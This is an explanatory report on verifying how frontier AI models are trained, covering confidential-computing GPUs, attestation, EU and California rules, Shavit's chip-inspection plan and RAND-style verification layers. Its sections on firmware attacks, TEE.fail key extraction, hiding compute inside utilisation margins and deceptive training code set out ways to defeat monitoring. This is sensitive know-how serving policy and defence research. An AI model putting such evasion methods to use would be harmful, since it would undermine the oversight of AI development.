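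| Generation | GPUs in one protected environment | Traffic between these GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1, or all 8 in a server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | 72 | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

NVIDIA announced the Rubin rack in January 2026, and partners were expected to start selling it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Even with 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would need more than 220 racks. A verifier would have to check the reports from every rack and find another way to protect the traffic between racks.

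NVIDIA now also offers a version for AI labs that use dedicated machines in someone else's data centre. The lab operates and verifies the environment itself and keeps the data centre's owner out, which protects the lab's secrets from the owner. An outside verifier, however, needs protection from the lab.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. With protection, a finished model ran about 1% to 3% slower on well-adapted software and 30% to 40% slower on some standard software. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal speed, but its own tests on the newer B300 show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%.

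Training slowed down more, with each step taking 13% longer for a conventional model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size. All the extra time came from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown as 10% to 13%, but this leaves out their test of the 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers, which took 24% longer. That result matters because companies increasingly train in such short formats.

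How much confidential mode would slow down a large cluster is unknown. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but on the tested system they can't do this in confidential mode. The data have to go through the main processors instead, over an encrypted connection that carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, compared with the 50 gigabytes per second that a 400-gigabit network link can carry. Newer hardware standards should eventually restore the direct route. Confidential mode also disables some of the tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, which would be a nuisance in a long training run.

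### Audits and training runs so far

The clearest published use of protected hardware for checking AI models is auditing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside such hardware. The provider loads the model, and the auditor loads the test program and the questions. The hardware runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public registry. Users can then check that they are using the model that passed, which prevents a provider from showing an auditor one model and serving another.

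Researchers have mostly used protected hardware to check training rather than to run all of it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), ordinary GPUs fine-tune the model at full speed and record commitments to their intermediate results. The client can later have a protected processor recompute a sample of those results. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) concerns differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. A protected processor generates the noise, updates the weights, and rechecks a random sample of the heavy calculations, which run on an untrusted GPU.

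Both designs resemble Wahby's, in which a slow trusted chip checks a fast one. They work with GPUs that have no security features but, like other spot checks, can miss small changes. There appears to be no public case of a large language model trained entirely in attested hardware so that an outsider could verify the run. Asad and Grunseid's training tests measured only speed.

### Firmware and physical attacks

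Firmware starts before the operating system, so an attacker who alters the firmware can interfere with everything that runs later. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the whole machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that it could be catastrophic if the wrong person gained access to this controller. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs do not give the controller any customer data. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware protection, published a demonstration with NVIDIA of how a compromise below the operating system could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it (Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*).

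Measured boot can reveal altered firmware if the report covers the component that runs it, but it can't reveal a flaw in firmware that the chip maker approved or a malicious circuit in the chip.

Attestation also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that, according to SC Media, extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems using cheap equipment. Someone with such a key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The attack requires physical access to the server. Two similar attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on systems with an older type of memory.

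SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that they also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it relies on the virtual machine that the Intel or AMD processor protects. Signatures from two chip makers on a report are therefore not necessarily independent checks, since breaking the processor's protection was enough to defeat both.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent attacks of this kind. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the new research did not change this position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Yet two months earlier, NVIDIA's white paper had listed protection against devices that tap a computer's memory connections as one of its goals. NVIDIA's customers therefore depend on processors whose makers do not promise that protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware solution as unrealistic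 for now, because it would require changing how the processor encrypts its memory.

Locked rooms and vetted technicians reduce the risk of physical tampering when a company rents GPUs from a large cloud, but they don't help a verifier when the trainer owns the data centre, because the trainer can open its own servers. An attestation report from such a site is good evidence if the suspected cheat is an employee with only remote access, but weak evidence if it is the organisation itself.

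### Why the chip maker matters more between states

A verifier who accepts NVIDIA's attestation trusts the company at every stage. NVIDIA puts the key in the GPU, signs the firmware, publishes the expected measurements and runs a service that compares them. Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's signing keys could make a fake GPU look genuine or approve altered firmware, and the reports would still pass. The verifier must also trust Intel or AMD, whichever made the processor, in the same way.

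A client that rents computing can usually accept this. The chip maker has little to gain from helping a cloud operator cheat a customer, and much to lose if caught. The chip maker and cloud operator are not completely independent, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the main confidential computing services as essentially joint products of the two. But the client already depends on the same chips to calculate correctly, and it can go to court if something goes wrong.

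Rival states have much less reason to accept the chip maker as a neutral party. If China wanted to verify an American training run on NVIDIA GPUs, it would have to trust reports that an American company vouches for. It might suspect the US government of ordering that company to approve special firmware or hand over its keys. If the United States wanted to verify a Chinese run on the same GPUs, it could trust the company, but China would have the machines, and a state could afford much more elaborate physical attacks than a university laboratory. If the Chinese run used Chinese chips, American verifiers would face both problems, because China would control the signing keys as well as the servers. Any plan to monitor hardware under a treaty has to deal with both distrust of the chip maker and physical tampering.

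## What governments can check now and what has been proposed

Governments do not yet monitor AI chips to find out how developers train their models. The laws in force depend mostly on developers' own reports, backed by powers to ask questions and impose fines.

### Duties on developers in Europe and California

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template for this summary, companies name the large public datasets they used and, for text they copied from the web, list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. They do not have to list individual documents. They must also keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how much computing the training took, and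 give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

According to the Act's preamble, the AI Office should check that companies publish the summary, but should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. A dataset that a company left out of the summary could therefore go unnoticed unless someone had another reason to look for it.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. An H100 running at 40% of its nominal peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a cluster of 16,000 would pass the threshold in about 18 days. The developer counts the operations itself and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the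 model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which can include access to the source code. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission false information can also lead to a fine.

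These powers make it risky to lie, but they give a verifier little evidence for checking a claim. Source code shows what a program would do, but it doesn't show that the trainer ran it on the declared data. The Act doesn't require trainers to commit to their data before a run, or to save the checkpoints that a replay would need.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It mainly addresses a model's risks and contains little about provenance.

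The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China all include self-reporting, but argues that this cannot replace outside verification.

### Shavit's plan to inspect chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check training runs without relying on developers' word. It would work both for a regulator overseeing companies and for countries checking one another. The difficulty is to show that a trainer did not carry out a forbidden run. Shavit's answer is to make the trainer account for everything its chips did:

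1. Each AI chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Attestation shows that the chip is running this firmware.
2. For every model it trains, the trainer keeps a transcript with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips.
4. The trainer matches each snapshot to one of its transcripts. At first, both sides can work with hashes, so the inspectors do not see the weights or the data.
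5. The two sides check together, in a secure setting, that the transcript would have led to the snapshot. This involves replaying parts of the training.
6. Countries that produce chips track them from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large run.

Shavit helped to design proof-of-training-data, published later the same year, which deals with the fifth step.

A modest sample can be enough because a large run uses many chips. Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for a secret run. If all 2,000 have saved a snapshot of the secret model, inspectors who read 150 randomly chosen logs have a 95% chance of finding one. If only half have, the inspectors need to read about 300 logs for the same chance. Unlike imaging a chip's circuits, reading its log does not destroy it, so inspectors can come back regularly. But the plan depends on the tracking in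 the last step, because if the trainer keeps the 2,000 chips at a site the inspectors don't know about, the inspectors could read every log at the declared site and find nothing.

A verifier with access to the transcripts could check how much computing a run used, whether the data included code for cyber-attacks, or what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. It could also test the resulting model. A treaty could combine these checks, for example by capping test scores only for models with more than a certain amount of training in writing code.

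Shavit compares the plan to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1970. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to check how a country uses them. AI chips pose a similar problem, because useful models and dangerous ones need the same hardware.

The plan does not cover small models, most fine-tuning, or copies of a model after training. Companies had also sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Shavit presented the plan as a set of open technical problems, not as a system ready for use.

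### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drawing on 18 expert interviews. Most of the team worked at RAND, an American research organisation. They assume that a state may be determined to cheat and that its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers may all help. They consider only large-scale activity, defined as thousands of advanced AI chips working for several months.

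The verifier has to establish four things:

- The trainer did what it declared.
- The declared training followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large job.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to get around, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. Baker's team therefore looked for several independent ways to check all four, and found six, which it calls layers.

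| Layer | Evidence about data and code | Evidence about computing | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chip time behind each record | Much research, and possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of programs and data passing between chips | Traffic that no declared job explains | New devices and methods of analysis |
| Analog sensors, combined with replay | Replay of declared work | Power use and hours of operation | Sensors, a secure cluster and better estimates of chip use |
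| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Reports of secret runs or data centres | Little |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Inconsistent answers | Little |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | The same sources | Little for states with strong agencies |

Even the full system would not account for every document. Baker's team says the system's scope would include a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but might not include a rule about all of it, because a trainer could break that rule with a small amount of computing. The 250 documents in Souly's poisoning experiments would be far fewer than these methods are meant to detect.

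### Making the chips report on themselves

Security features in the chips could reveal the most, because the chips have direct access to the code and data. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced the result. The chip could also count the certificates in storage that nobody can reset, so that a trainer couldn't delete one without the gap being detectable.

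In a more drastic version, the chip would stop working unless the verifier kept renewing its licence. This would make hidden data centres useless, but it would also let the verifier shut down a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

They doubt that current chips are secure enough for any of this. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. If the flaws were in the circuits, the chips would have to be replaced, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

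Firmware that reports on itself also has Thompson's problem, since malicious firmware could report that it is clean. Baker's team suggests taking some chips apart and scanning the memory that stores the first program run at start-up. Imaging a whole H100 with one microscope might take years, so examiners could strip several copies of a chip down to different layers and image them all at once, or scan only the part that handles security.

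Three technical problems need work before states could rely on this layer. The system software must recognise the code, weights and data even if the trainer disguises them. Examiners need a way to confirm that a scanned circuit matches its published design. The security features also need open, thoroughly tested designs, which chip makers must then adopt.

### Watching the chips from outside

Separate devices would avoid the need to trust the AI chips, and technicians could add some of them to existing data centres.

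Network taps copy data passing between machines, as in the June 2026 design for zero-knowledge proofs. A tap between individual GPUs would reveal the most, but these connections use proprietary technology and carry terabytes per second. Connections between servers are easier to tap and carry around 100 gigabytes per second. Even that would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep a random sample or process the data immediately. The main unsolved problem is how to tell from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Encryption is another obstacle, because a trainer using confidential mode would have to share the key or turn that mode off.

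Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. They reveal little about data or code, but they can help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. One of the methods that Baker's team describes uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, so the verifier has to estimate what a well-run job could achieve.

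Suppose 16,000 H100s train a model for 60 days, or 23 million chip-hours, at 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours, even though the trainer is honest. If the verifier accepts gaps of this size, a dishonest trainer who achieves 50% could use the spare 4.6 million chip-hours for about 8 × 10^24 undeclared operations, close to the EU's threshold. More detailed measurements could narrow the gap, but Baker and colleagues expect this layer to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

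The sensors only help if the declared work is genuine, so the verifier would also replay random parts of it on hardware it trusts. The trainer might write training code that deceives the replay. As a precaution, the verifier could require every update to have the form

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g₁, …, g_i),

where W_i is the set of weights before update i, the g's are the gradients so far, and u is a short, simple function. The verifier could then calculate the gradients with its own program. This would leave much less room for hidden instructions, but Baker's team does not know which set of checks would rule out every forgery.

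Research on this layer would need to produce better tests for deceptive code and data, more accurate estimates of how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use, and server enclosures that resist tampering. Achieving small margins of error might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

### Asking the people involved

Developing a large model takes many people. OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, Meta's list for Llama 3 has 529, and Google DeepMind's list for Gemini has 1,254. Any of these people might know about an undeclared dataset or a secret training run, and so might the technicians who maintain the data centre.

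Baker's team outlines a whistleblower programme in which relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. Because many people would go, the employer could not easily tell who had reported something. Employees could compare the trainer's declarations with what they know from their own work. An engineer who had prepared a dataset, for example, could notice that the declarations left it out. Rewards or asylum could encourage people to come forward. The US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

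Staff might accidentally disclose information in interviews. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's cooperation, but they may struggle to convince third countries without revealing their sources.

All three methods could fail if only a small, loyal group knows about the violation. They may also weaken as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people take part. But they need no new technology, so states could use them at short notice. They would also make the technical layers harder to defeat. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker's team that a change to a chip's masks normally goes through several layers of approval, so inserting a hardware Trojan there might require many accomplices.

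### How long the technical tools might take

Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They recommend building prototypes, trying them in pilot programmes, and then asking the best available attackers to break them before manufacturing them in quantity. The funding they mention was small, at $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-based methods more broadly.

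*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, is more optimistic and argues that large data centres could be verified within a few years with serious effort. Its scheme requires special monitoring hardware in those data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can analyse confidential information.

More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the same tools in May 2026 at a workshop held by the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to the workshop summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants gave much of their attention to proving which model a company is running, because current methods seem able to do this and companies have their own reasons to want it. The summary lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computing used, as a direction for future research. Participants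 also wanted systems that do not require companies to modify or replace hardware in their data centres. Baker presented one such idea, in which chips would prove what is in their memory or that they have erased it.

In the 2026 blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) argues that an agreement to pause training signed today would mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, because better verification tools aren't finished. Those tools would let countries turn the data centres back on for permitted work.

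### Cooperation between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system would not require either side to open its training runs to inspection.

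Two months later, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that governments must first turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Baker's whistleblowers and interviews seem to belong under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and sensors under infrastructure.

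Shih and colleagues also consider how to do verification research that both countries can trust, since a monitoring device that one country developed alone could arouse the same suspicion as that country's chips. Baker's team suggests simple, open designs for such devices, which both sides have inspected and perhaps developed together. Shih's team notes that the methods are at different stages of development and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and companies.

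### Must both sides trust the same chips?

Shavit's plan and Baker's first layer rely on attestation from the trainer's own chips. The workshop summary also describes such attestation as insufficient by itself against a state. Some participants want to solve this with open hardware designs that anyone can inspect, while others would measure the chips from outside.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes a design that separates collecting evidence from analyzing it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also outlines this design. Network taps record what the AI chips send and receive, and the system commits to these records so that later changes can be detected. Computers with no outside connection then examine a random sample. The design does not rely on the AI chips to report their own activity, so it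 matters less who made them.

A commenter objected that both sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, because a government and its companies could build data centres that the verifier does not know about. The draft's author agreed, but considered the problem outside the design's scope and expected its solution to be more political than technical. Both sides must also be able to trust the taps and the computers that analyse the records. These are probably easier to trust than a leading AI chip, because they can be simpler and slower, and each side can inspect them before use.

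### The objection that inspection exposes secrets

Developers who would not show their weights and data to a rival may not want to show them to inspectors either, and states have the same concern about military and intelligence secrets. An article in Lawfare accepts that competition limits what states and companies will reveal, but argues that cryptography can let each side prove compliance without revealing private data. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the same argument.

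These replies are right in principle, but zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for large training runs. Baker's team adds that the existing systems it reviewed do not hide a model's architecture, which companies often keep secret too. Confidential computing is faster, but it protects secrets only if the underlying hardware is sound, so it can't settle the dispute over whose chips to trust.

Baker and colleagues describe a more practical arrangement, a "trusted cluster" that each side secures against the other. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The trainer controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves. The cluster can take in the weights and data but lets out only a little information, such as "pass" or "fail".

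Human inspectors who receive only a verdict would find it hard to follow up a suspicious finding, but each further detail they receive could reveal something confidential. AI inspectors might ease this problem because the two sides could erase the AI's memory after the inspection, but Baker's team considers it unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.

Narrower questions would also limit what an inspection exposes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists claims that could be checked, including that a training run follows agreed code and data. Some tools would work for several rules and others for only one, so Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most before it builds the tools to check them.
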